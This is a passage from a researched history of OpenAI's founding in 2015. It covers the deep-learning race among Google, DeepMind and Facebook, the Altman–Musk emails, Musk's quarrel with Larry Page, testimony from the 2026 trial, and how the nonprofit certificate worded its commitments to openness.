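# The founding of OpenAI in 2015 and its promise of open research

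## AI research in 2015 and the companies that led it

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for its chatbot ChatGPT. The entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Sam Altman and a small group of engineers and scientists announced it on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. The founders promised to work for the benefit of humanity rather than of shareholders and to share their research with the world, and they said that donors had committed $1 billion. They acted partly out of fear that Google, then the strongest company in the field, would control advanced AI alone.

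OpenAI today is a very large business under the formal control of a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints the board of a for-profit corporation, OpenAI Group, and held 26% of its shares when both took their present form in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. By December 2026 the company was seeking new money at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Musk, who had long since fallen out with Altman, sued over the change in structure and told a jury in Oakland that "it's not OK to steal a charity". Altman and OpenAI replied that there had never been a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the court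 dismissed Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late. Musk has said that he will appeal. The jurors did not rule on the allegations themselves, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), so the trial left open what the founders promised in 2015 and to whom.

### Deep learning, compute and AGI

Most of the excitement about AI in 2015 was about deep learning. To make software find cats in photographs, a programmer can try writing rules about ears and whiskers. Researchers took roughly this approach for decades, with poor results. In deep learning, the programmer instead builds a neural network, which consists of layers of simple numerical units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer.

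At first the weights are random and the answers worthless. To train the network, the computer runs a labelled photograph through it and measures how far the output is from the right label. It works out whether slightly increasing each weight would reduce or increase the error, then nudges the weight in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this with more photographs. After enough rounds, the network can recognise cats in pictures that were not in the training set, although nobody has written a description of a cat into the program. In OpenAI's launch statement, *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described such networks as architectures that "can twist themselves into a wide range of algorithms", depending on the data.

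The idea was old. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had co-written a landmark 1986 paper on back-propagation, the procedure that assigns each weight its share of the error, but most of the field then neglected it for more than twenty years. A contest in the autumn of 2012 changed companies' minds. In the ImageNet challenge, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and a program scored a miss when the right label was not among its five best guesses. Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Sutskever, entered a network with 60 million weights, trained on 1.2 million images. It missed 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The previous year's winner had improved on its predecessor by less than three percentage points.

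Krizhevsky trained the network in five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. These cards perform thousands of small multiplications at once, the kind of calculation used in neural networks. Researchers call this processing power "compute", and the Toronto result suggested that a laboratory with more compute and more data could train larger networks and get better answers. Google had a great deal of both. Peter Norvig, one of its research directors, told MIT Technology Review that the company's pitch to Hinton was, "Would you like to run models that are 100 times bigger than anyone else's?"

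In 2015 these networks could do only narrow tasks, and one that recognised objects could not transcribe speech. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. In the launch statement, Brockman and Sutskever used "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing, a system that matches people on "virtually every intellectual task". The AP's definition is more demanding, describing AGI as a better-than-human form of AI. Brockman and Sutskever declined to guess when human-level AI would arrive, and they had reason to be cautious, because researchers had once expected to learn how to build a general intelligence by building a program that could play chess. The winning chess programs relied on searching through a huge number of moves, a method that was useful for far fewer other problems than people had hoped.

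### Google, Facebook and the universities

Few people in 2012 knew how to make deep networks work, and most of them were academics. Hinton and his two students formed a company with no products, DNNresearch, and auctioned it that December from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe during the field's main annual conference. Metz (2021), in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, describes Hinton setting out for the sale by bus with a back so bad that he had not sat down since 2005. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and a small London start-up, DeepMind. Google won with a bid of $44 million, according to 3M's company blog, in effect paying that sum for three people.

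Other companies followed. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who had pioneered networks for reading images. Baidu hired Andrew Ng of Stanford, who had helped start Google's deep-learning group. The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport* traces several of these moves to one Canadian-funded research programme that Hinton had led, and treats the scandal as a symptom of the same shift from universities to companies. The ImageNet contest had been a competition among academics, but companies now badly wanted to win it, and a Baidu team had broken its rules by running far more trial entries than the organisers allowed.

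The companies had commercial reasons to invest in AI. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, listed self-driving cars, facial recognition and online advertising among its uses at the time. Technology companies spent about $8.5 billion on deals in 2015 as they raced to expand in AI, according to the data firm Quid, cited in The Economist's *Million-Dollar Babies*. That article was mainly about universities' trouble keeping their best people. Universities still trained nearly everyone the companies hired, and there were strong groups at Toronto, Stanford, Berkeley and Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio had stayed in academia, but universities could not match the companies' salaries or computing power.

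Google was in the strongest position because it had two leading groups. Google Brain, in California, began in 2011, and its work was closely tied to the company's products. In 2012 its researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on unlabeled stills from YouTube videos, and found that one of the network's units had come to respond to cats. Hinton and Sutskever joined the group after the auction.

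The other leading company was DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010 with the stated goal of building general intelligence, a term many academics then considered slightly disreputable. Google confirmed on 27 January 2014 that it had bought DeepMind but refused to disclose the price. AFP's report that day, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), cited other press accounts that put it at $400 million to $500 million, and *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (Kopytoff, 2014) gave the same range. The Conversation reported £400 million, then worth about $660 million. The true price was probably somewhere between those figures. Facebook had reportedly also been in talks to buy DeepMind, but they ended in 2013.

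Kopytoff explained the purchase by Google's wish to predict what its users want before they ask. That may be partly right, but DeepMind's best-known work had nothing to do with search. In February 2015 its researchers reported that one program, given only the screen image and the score, had learned to play 49 Atari video games, and that on 29 of them it reached more than three quarters of a professional tester's score. The games were simple, but the result was interesting because the same program, with the same settings, had learned all of them, which made it look like a small step away from narrow AI.

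As an unusual condition of the sale, DeepMind's founders wanted an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology, and Google agreed to set one up. Neither company would later say who sat on the board, so outsiders could not judge whether it restrained Google.

### Four founders in early 2015

Musk, then 43, ran the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. Altman, 29, was president of Y Combinator (YC), which makes small investments in very young companies and advises them extensively in return for part ownership. He was not a researcher, but the job made him one of the best-connected people in Silicon Valley.

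Brockman, the chief technology officer of the online payments company Stripe, was known as an engineer and a builder of engineering teams. Of the four, only Sutskever did AI research for a living. In 2014, he and two colleagues at Google Brain showed that a deep network could translate English into French by processing a whole sentence and then producing the translation one word at a time.

### What a nonprofit may do with its money

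In American law, a nonprofit is a corporation without owners, so nobody can hold shares in it or sell it and keep the proceeds. If it serves a purpose the tax code favours, such as charity, education or science, it can apply for exemption under section 501(c)(3). Once exempt, it pays no income tax on what it earns in pursuit of that purpose, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

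A nonprofit can make a profit, despite its name. It can charge for its work, save the surplus, pay its staff what comparable employers pay, and own a business. It cannot pass the surplus to founders, directors or other insiders, either as dividends or as salaries beyond what their work is reasonably worth. It also cannot back candidates for political office. If it closes, its remaining assets must go to another charity or to a public purpose.

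OpenAI's own case shows how much wealth a nonprofit can hold through its right to own a business. The nonprofit entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with about $167 billion in shares and rights to shares, more than any other American charity, according to New York Times reporting cited in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

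Tax law also normally treats an organisation that depends on gifts from a few rich people as a private foundation, with stricter rules about its dealings with those people. To avoid this, it usually has to get about a third of its support from the wider public or from government, and only a small part of a very large gift from one donor counts towards that third.

Every year, a tax-exempt nonprofit files a public return, the Form 990, which lists its income, spending and top salaries. The federal tax authority and state attorneys general enforce the rules, and the attorneys general can sue over the misuse of charitable assets. For this reason, a group of nonprofits led by the San Francisco Foundation complained to California's attorney general that OpenAI "has failed to protect its charitable assets" (TechRepublic, *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*), and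 OpenAI (2025) wrote to the same office to insist that the nonprofit would stay in control.

Treasury regulations require a tax-exempt scientific nonprofit to do research in the public interest. A nonprofit meets this requirement if it makes its results, including patents, available to everyone on the same terms. It can also qualify by publishing scientific findings or seeking a cure for a disease, so a laboratory can keep its tax exemption without giving away everything it makes.

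### Papers, code, patents and trained models

A promise to share research can cover several things that differ in how useful they are to the recipient. The Toronto network of 2012 is a convenient example because, in its case, almost all of them eventually became public.

Hinton and his students described their method in a conference *paper*. A skilled reader with the images and suitable hardware could rebuild the network from it, after working out some details that the paper omitted. Krizhevsky also released the *code* that trained the network on graphics cards. This spared others most of the work of rebuilding it, though they still needed the data and days of computing. Researchers at Berkeley then trained their own copy and posted the *trained model*, a file of roughly 240 megabytes containing its 60 million weights. Anyone who downloaded it could classify photographs the same day, or adapt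 the network to a new task with far fewer images than training from scratch would take. A model released this way is said to have "open weights".

A *patent* is a legal right to stop others from using an invention. The Toronto group's paper relied on dropout, a technique in which the computer switches off a random half of certain units at each training step so that the network does not just memorise its examples. Anyone could read how to do this, but Google still applied for a patent on it, with Sutskever among the named inventors. A laboratory that shares a patent gives up the power to sue people for using the invention, but sharing reveals nothing new because patent offices publish the contents anyway.

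By 2015, company laboratories were already sharing a lot of their work, partly because the academics they hired expected to keep publishing. Google released TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, a month before OpenAI's launch. OpenAI's launch statement said that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that it would share any patents. It did not mention sharing trained models. This omission mattered little in 2015, when a student could retrain a leading network in a week on two graphics cards. As models require more compute to train, papers and code become less useful to readers who cannot afford to do the training themselves.

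## Deciding to start a rival to Google

In the spring of 2015, Musk and Altman spent weeks discussing their fear that large profit-seeking companies, above all Google, would control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Starting a laboratory was an odd response, because Musk thought AI might destroy humanity, and people who believe that about a technology don't usually set out to build it. He and Altman had at least four other options, and Musk had already tried three of them.

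### The alternatives to a new laboratory

Nobody in the group tried to stop AI development altogether, although that would have removed the danger instead of managing it. Companies in several countries were investing heavily and the main methods were public, so a ban would have needed the agreement of many governments that were showing no interest in one.

Regulation was more realistic, since a law would bind Google and its competitors alike without anyone having to build a rival system. According to Isaacson's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), Musk met President Obama alone in May 2015, explained the risk and suggested regulating AI. Musk said that "Obama got it," but he came away thinking that the president would not act. This is Musk's own account. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that when OpenAI's lawyers cross-examined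 him in 2026, they questioned whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about AI safety. Altman was also planning to publish a letter about regulation.

Musk had tried hardest to influence DeepMind from inside. Its founders took the danger of AI seriously, and Hassabis had helped give Musk the idea that AI was dangerous. Over lunch at SpaceX in 2012, Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve humanity if a disaster destroyed civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of disasters, because superintelligent machines could follow the colonists to Mars. Musk soon invested $5 million in DeepMind, partly to keep an eye on it. He also told Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive at the time, about the company. That may have helped interest Google in buying it, according to *Book review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity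 Machine*.

At the end of 2013, Musk heard that Google was about to buy DeepMind, and he and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise enough money to stop the sale. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour on Skype in an upstairs closet, trying to talk Hassabis out of selling. Musk argued that Page should not control the future of AI. Hassabis sold to Google anyway. Musk made a profit but lost his stake and any influence that came with it. He still had a seat on the ethics board that Google had promised to set up.

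Musk had also paid for safety research outside the companies. In January 2015 he spoke about the possible consequences of very rapid AI progress at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to human survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke in the same session, and DeepMind's Shane Legg was on the panel. Musk gave the institute $10 million that year (The New York Times, 2018). Grants like this are cheap and create no new competitor, but an outside researcher who works out how to make an AI system safe cannot make Google use the answer.

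Their own laboratory would let Musk and Altman decide what to build and how carefully to build it. It might also attract researchers who would otherwise work for Google. But it would cost far more than grants, and it would add another developer to a competition that already frightened them.

### Altman's emails of May and June 2015

Altman proposed the laboratory on the evening of 25 May 2015, in a six-sentence email that later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it. He began by saying that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not", but he gave no reasons. The claim is plausible, but it is only about stopping AI for good. Governments or companies might still have slowed it down, giving safety researchers more time, and Altman did not discuss this.

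Altman then wrote that, if AI was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Again he gave no reason, perhaps because he and Musk had already talked about Google at length. Taken literally, his argument applies to Facebook or Baidu as much as to a new nonprofit. It supports his proposal only if the people starting the new laboratory would handle AI better than Google.

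Altman suggested that YC might start a "Manhattan Project for AI", a reference to the American programme that brought together many of the best physicists to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. He thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so AI researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, while the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". He added that the project would of course comply with all regulation and support it aggressively. The comparison with the bomb was more awkward than he may have intended, because many of the physicists had joined for fear that Germany would get the bomb first, and the German programme turned out to be far behind.

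Musk replied two hours later: "Probably worth a conversation."

On 24 June, Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. It is among the court documents in Internal Tech Emails' *The Tech Emails Files*. The laboratory would aim to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and seemingly the safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare YC building in Mountain View, and five people, including Altman and Musk, would govern the project. Researchers would receive a salary and shares in YC's start-ups, so their wealth would not depend on what they built. They would keep discussing which work to open-source and which to hold back.

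Altman asked Musk to come in about once a month to talk to the researchers. If Musk didn't have time, Altman said, his public support would still help with hiring. Altman also suggested delaying the letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, because he expected more people to support the letter then. Musk answered that night: "Agree on all."

In May, Altman wanted someone other than Google to build general AI first, and by June he wanted the new laboratory to do it. He had also decided to start building before campaigning for rules, although he had promised in May to support them.

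### What the plan took for granted

Altman's reasoning depends on some premises that he did not state. A simple model makes them easier to see. Suppose that without a new laboratory Google would build AGI first, and that things would then go well with probability *g*. With a new laboratory, there is some probability *q* that it gets there before Google, and in that case things go well with probability *n*. Suppose also that competition makes both developers hurry, which reduces the chance of a good outcome by *c* whoever wins. Founding the laboratory then improves the overall chance of a good outcome only if

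*q* × (*n* − *g*) > *c*

If the newcomer has a 20% chance of winning and would be ten percentage points more likely than Google to make things go well, founding it raises the chance of a good outcome by two percentage points. If hurrying lowers that chance by more, founding the laboratory makes the world less safe. The model leaves out the possibility that a strong rival might make Google behave better even if Google still won. Musk often made this argument, and in 2018 he wrote of keeping Google "honest". Neither he nor Altman seems to have done any such calculation in 2015.

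The difference between *n* and *g* matters much only if one developer can win outright, because who is first is less important if several reach AGI at about the same time. One developer could win through a "hard takeoff", a hypothetical scenario in which a roughly human-level system improves itself so quickly that nobody can catch up. Another way to win would be economic. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified for Musk in 2026, described a "winner-take-all" risk in which a handful of early companies come to control most of the world's economic activity, according to Local News Matters. This would still leave a handful of winners, so it supports Altman's premise less than a hard takeoff would.

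Musk thought DeepMind might soon win outright. In February 2016 he wrote that its chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever was more cautious, replying that researchers still lacked key ideas. He listed several unsolved problems, such as learning without labelled examples and applying what a system has learned in one task to another.

The founders also had to believe that control by Google would be worse than competition with it. Their most general argument was that nobody should control AGI alone. Powerful people normally depend on others, such as workers, soldiers and voters, who can refuse to cooperate. Someone who controlled machines that could do nearly all of their work would depend on those people much less. Good intentions would not be enough protection, because a leader can change his mind or be replaced by someone worse.

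This argument applies to every developer, including OpenAI, and is hard to reconcile with a plan to build the first general AI. Altman's answer in June was to distribute the technology widely, which he assumed would be safer. Sutskever and Brockman later used the argument against Musk himself. When he wanted control of a planned for-profit company in September 2017, they wrote to him: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They said it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

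Musk's objection was often narrower. He distrusted Page, and later Hassabis. If the problem is one unsuitable owner, a better owner solves it, and Musk attempted roughly that when he tried to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind.

The weakest premise at the time was probably that a newcomer could catch up with Google. Altman testified that he almost did not start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk told the same jury that Google then had all the money, computers and talent. He was exaggerating, since Facebook and the universities had strong researchers too. But Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant company in machine learning.

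The plan seemed reasonable because the founders believed that people mattered more than machines. In the same email of February 2016, Sutskever wrote that "powerful ideas are produced by top people" and that large clusters of computers were useful but less important. If he was right, a laboratory that hired enough of the best 50 researchers could compete with a much richer one. OpenAI did eventually catch up. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), observers widely thought that Google had fallen behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Altman was right that a newcomer could compete, but the founders had underestimated the cost, and by then OpenAI had raised billions of dollars from Microsoft.

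Another weakness of the argument that AI is coming anyway and that one's own group would handle it best is that any group can make it. DeepMind's founders believed in 2010 that their understanding of the risks made them the right people to build AGI. In 2021, a group of OpenAI employees who disliked its commercial direction left to found Anthropic and build AI under tighter controls. Each group may have been sincere, and one of them may even have been right, but each decision added a competitor.

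### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

Musk gave the jury a simpler explanation in April 2026. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he said. The word means someone who favours humans over future digital life-forms.

Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two guests, write that this quarrel took place at Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. Musk and Page sat near a fire pit after dinner, and others gathered to listen. Page said that humans would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best one won. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity. Page then called him a specieist, which Musk later described as "the last straw".

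If the party was in July, the insult cannot have prompted the decision, because Altman had proposed the laboratory in May and Musk had agreed to the plan on 24 June. It could have made Musk more determined to carry out the plan. Isaacson dates the quarrel to Musk's birthday party in 2013. That would put the insult before the decision, but about two years before the founding. Musk himself testified that it happened in 2015, and Rivlin (2025) also dates a bitter argument to that summer. The 2015 date has better support, though the two men often talked about AI late into the night and may have had a similar argument more than once.

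Musk's account of what Page said was also harsher in court. In Isaacson's version, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, since this would just be the next stage of evolution. Musk testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. The difference matters because someone can think conscious machines would be as valuable as people without being indifferent to human extinction. None of these accounts quotes Page giving his own side.

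The quarrel may not have ended the friendship. Metz and colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. But PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* reported that Musk said in a September 2025 deposition that Page stopped being his friend because Musk had recruited Sutskever from Google. Musk had told a similar story two years earlier, when he recalled telling Page that a "countervailing force" would not have been necessary if Page had been less cavalier about safety (Fortune, 2023). By Musk's account, founding OpenAI helped cause the break.

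### What the founders said under oath

In 2026, Musk also made claims that gave him a larger part in founding OpenAI than the 2015 emails show. He implied that OpenAI had been his idea, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial*. He also explained its form by asking what the opposite of Google would be and answering, "An open-source nonprofit." In the emails, Altman proposed a nonprofit, and his June plan left open how much of the work to share. Musk may have suggested these things earlier in conversation, so the emails do not prove him wrong.

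Altman told the jury that he and the others started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", as Fortune (2026) reported. His talk of a "distributed" future in June 2015 gives this some support. But in his May email he objected only to Google, and the group of five that he proposed a month later was very small. The principle also helped him explain in court why he had resisted Musk's attempts to gain control. He did not invent it for the trial, though, since Musk wrote in April 2016 that the founders had created OpenAI to keep the power of AI widely distributed and out of the control of any one company or person.

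Brockman described a more personal motive. He testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis and talked about him "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years. At a dinner about AI with Musk and Altman, the first question he remembered Musk asking was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?", according to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*. Brockman was a defendant and had a reason to make Musk look obsessive, but Musk's own emails support his account. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if the company won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In the same email, he warned that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" if it did not hire the best people.

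### DeepMind's side

Hassabis and his co-founders had reason to think of themselves as the careful ones. They had made the ethics board and a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology conditions of the sale. According to Metz and colleagues, Facebook offered the founders more money than Google did but refused both conditions. Hassabis had other reasons to prefer Google, including its promise of enough computing power. Even so, accepting less money in return for oversight is better evidence of concern about safety than a statement in an interview would be.

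Hassabis also had his own idea of a Manhattan Project, in which he hoped to bring the best scientists together in a secluded research centre to develop safe superintelligence as a single team. Supporters of this approach call it a "singleton". Its main advantage is that a team with no rival close behind can stop to fix a problem without losing its lead. Windows Central reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks OpenAI's founders "torpedoed" a plan to use Google's lead in this way because they did not trust Hassabis with so much power. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years later, so he did not witness the decision. The plan also had serious weaknesses, because it depended on Google's managers letting Hassabis slow down when it mattered and on Facebook and Baidu staying behind.

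The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. The attendees included Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who later sat on OpenAI's board. Musk decided that the ethics board was basically worthless. Isaacson writes that it never met again, although Hassabis told reporters in January 2016 that it was "progressing very well".

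Isaacson implies that the disappointing meeting led Musk to look for other ways to counter Google. But according to the date Metz and colleagues give, Musk had accepted Altman's plan seven weeks before the meeting, so the meeting could not have prompted his original decision. The timing is also awkward for Musk because he took part in DeepMind's oversight while planning a competitor.

Hassabis felt betrayed. Mallaby talked with him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. He writes that Musk and Hoffman learned of DeepMind's plans at the meeting and used them to "double-cross him". The emails support only part of this complaint. Musk had a conflict of interest, but he did not get the idea of a rival laboratory from the meeting.

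Later events give some support to Musk's low opinion of Google's promises. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reports that the Pentagon reached an agreement in the spring of 2026 to use Google's Gemini models, which DeepMind develops, for "any lawful government purpose". This is hard to reconcile with the condition about military use that DeepMind's founders set when they sold the company to Google.

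### Ambition and rivalry

Many people think the founders mainly wanted to win. Axios says they acted largely because they wanted to develop AGI before Google and Hassabis, and the June email supports this. Mallaby goes further about Musk, writing that he was still bitter in 2015 about DeepMind's refusal to sell to him, and that if he could not be the one to build AI, "he wanted nobody to do so". Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury much the same thing: "What he cares about is Elon Musk being at the top."

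Neither source is neutral, since Savitt was defending Musk's opponents and Mallaby's account relies heavily on Hassabis, though Musk's later conduct fits what they say. In 2017 he tried to become chief executive of OpenAI and take majority control, and he later started his own for-profit AI company. But he also gave OpenAI at least $38 million without receiving any shares, and he had been warning about AI before OpenAI existed. He probably was afraid of AGI and also thought he was the right person to be in charge of it.

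The evidence about the others is thinner. Brockman wrote in his journal in August 2017, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?", and Musk's lawyer emphasized this at the trial. But Brockman wrote it two years after the decision, while the founders were discussing a for-profit company, so it is weak evidence of why he joined a nonprofit in 2015. An undated note by Altman, which PC Gamer guesses is from between 2016 and 2018, is more revealing. He wrote of "race dynamics vs Demis + brain", where "brain" probably means Google Brain, and added that "Being the Kings of AI is not so bad."

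Altman's first email to Musk did not mention safety, though the fuller plan a month later did. Even Altman's colleagues could not tell how much AGI mattered to him. In a letter of September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and "How does it connect to your political goals?"

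## Choosing a legal form and deciding who would control it

Altman and Musk agreed in June 2015 that a nonprofit foundation would own whatever the laboratory invented. They did not settle how close the foundation would be to YC, and they discussed its structure again on 20 November, three weeks before the launch. By then Brockman was sending job offers in the name of YC Research, YC's nonprofit research arm.

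Altman now proposed a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI. (Many American organisations incorporate in Delaware, even if they operate elsewhere, because its corporate law is detailed and predictable.) Musk replied within two hours that the laboratory should be "independent from (but supported by) YC", and that "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. A C corp is an ordinary business corporation, which has shareholders and pays tax on its profits.

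### YC, an independent nonprofit or an ordinary company

A laboratory inside YC would have been the easiest to start, because YC had a building, lawyers and a nonprofit arm. Altman planned to pay researchers partly in shares of YC's start-ups, so nobody would have become richer by rushing a discovery into a product. Musk objected that combining these shares with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". He did not explain further, but researchers paid this way would have had no financial stake in the laboratory's success and some reason to do favours for YC's companies, such as showing them results early.

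YC could not have owned a nonprofit, so its influence would have come from its money, its staff and its president, Altman. That influence might have put off researchers and other donors. Brockman told Musk two days later that he wanted the laboratory to enter the field "as a neutral group".

An independent nonprofit would look more neutral, but it still could not offer researchers shares in their own laboratory. It would also have trouble raising very large sums, because donors would get no share of any profits. A nonprofit can also borrow. OpenAI had a $10 million loan from Altman when it applied for tax exemption in 2016, according to The Peninsula's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The board would control the nonprofit, and a donor without a seat would have no vote, however much he gave.

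With an ordinary company, the founders could have given shares to researchers and sold them to investors, who might have put in far more money than donors would. But shareholders expect a return and elect the directors, so researchers would have had more reason to keep valuable results secret, and the biggest investor, probably Musk, would have had the most power.

Musk did not say in his one-sentence suggestion whether the parallel nonprofit could overrule the company, which was the most important point. A nonprofit that merely existed alongside the company could not stop it from putting profit before safety, but one that held most of the votes could. Sutskever raised this problem in September 2017, when the founders considered a similar plan. According to call notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he was not keen on keeping the nonprofit and adding a C corp, because "in some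 sense C-corp not beholden". He preferred a new organisation bound to the mission.

In 2015 the founders chose to make OpenAI an independent nonprofit. On 8 December Musk sent Altman a draft announcement that called it a nonprofit. He did not explain in his published emails why he had dropped the idea of a company.

### Plans for a board

In June, Altman had proposed that he and Musk govern the laboratory with Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The five would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" whenever the answer was not obvious. The head of the research team probably would not be one of them, so whoever led the work would not also decide how to use it. But all five were technology entrepreneurs, and Altman did not suggest any way for the public to replace them.

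By November the plan had changed so that Musk, Altman and Sutskever would form the board and then elect two outsiders by majority vote. Sutskever was also to lead the research, so Altman had given up the separation between the board and the research leadership that he wanted in June. The three insiders could outvote the two outsiders they chose.

Altman wanted the bylaws, a corporation's internal rules, to require the board's consent before staff released any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". The researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. The plan shows that three weeks before the founders promised the public openness, they expected they might have to keep some things secret.

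The rule would have had gaps. The board could vote on a danger only after somebody noticed it, and AI researchers disagree about what is dangerous. The rule also applied only to releases, so the laboratory could have built a dangerous system and used it internally without a vote. And if the board could amend its own bylaws, it could have removed the rule when it became inconvenient.

### The certificate of incorporation

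A certificate of incorporation creates a corporation and overrides its bylaws if the two conflict. Jonathan Levy, who became OpenAI's secretary and treasurer, signed and filed OpenAI's certificate on 8 December 2015, three days before the launch. OpenAI later sent a copy to California's attorney general with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The certificate has eight short articles, some of which only record details such as the name and address.

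Under the third article, OpenAI is a nonprofit "exclusively for charitable and/or educational purposes", and its specific purpose is to fund the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology. Read literally, this describes an organisation that pays for research by others, though OpenAI always did its own. The article does not mention safety, human-level AI or preventing one company from controlling it.

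The article then promises that the resulting technology "will benefit the public". That promise has no exceptions, but it is so general that almost any useful product could satisfy it. The promise about openness is more specific but much weaker. OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing software means publishing its code under a licence that lets anyone use and change it.

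Each part of that sentence gives OpenAI some room:

- "Will seek to" requires an attempt, not a result.
- "Technology" has no "all" in front of it, so the promise does not clearly cover everything OpenAI makes.
- "For the public benefit" may simply be the reason for open-sourcing. It may also be a condition, in which case OpenAI need not publish anything that it thinks would harm the public.
- "When applicable" has no definition, and the article does not name anyone to judge when open-sourcing applies. In practice the board would decide.

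The board would have had difficulty justifying under the certificate a decision never to try to open-source anything. It could easily have justified publishing some code and withholding whatever it considered dangerous. Withholding technology in order to sell it would have been harder to justify, because the board would have had to argue that the public gained more from what OpenAI did with the money than it would have gained from the code.

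The rules on private gain are much firmer, with no qualifiers such as "seek to" or "when applicable". Under the third article, OpenAI is "not organized for the private gain of any person". The fifth "irrevocably" dedicates its property to its charitable purposes and forbids any of its income or assets to "inure to the benefit of" a director, an officer or any other private person. It also includes the usual rule about where a charity's remaining assets go if it closes. The sixth article rules out shares. Charities need rules like these to qualify for tax exemption, so they are weak evidence of the founders' particular intentions.

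Under the 2015 certificate, nobody can own OpenAI, but the ban on private gain covers only the nonprofit's own property. It does not prevent the nonprofit from owning part of a company in which other people invest for profit, and the third article allows OpenAI to do anything lawful for a nonprofit that furthers its purposes.

The fourth article contains the usual ban on backing political candidates. It also bars OpenAI from making attempts to influence legislation a substantial part of its work, a limit that fitted badly with Altman's promise in May to support regulation aggressively.

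The founders had also left themselves free to change the certificate. In April 2020 OpenAI replaced the specific purpose it had stated in 2015 with ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", according to its brief in the lawsuit with Musk (OpenAI, 2025). Under the new wording, OpenAI "will seek to distribute" its technology for the public benefit when applicable. A company can distribute technology by selling access to it, so the new wording does not require open-sourcing.

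### The bylaws and the first board

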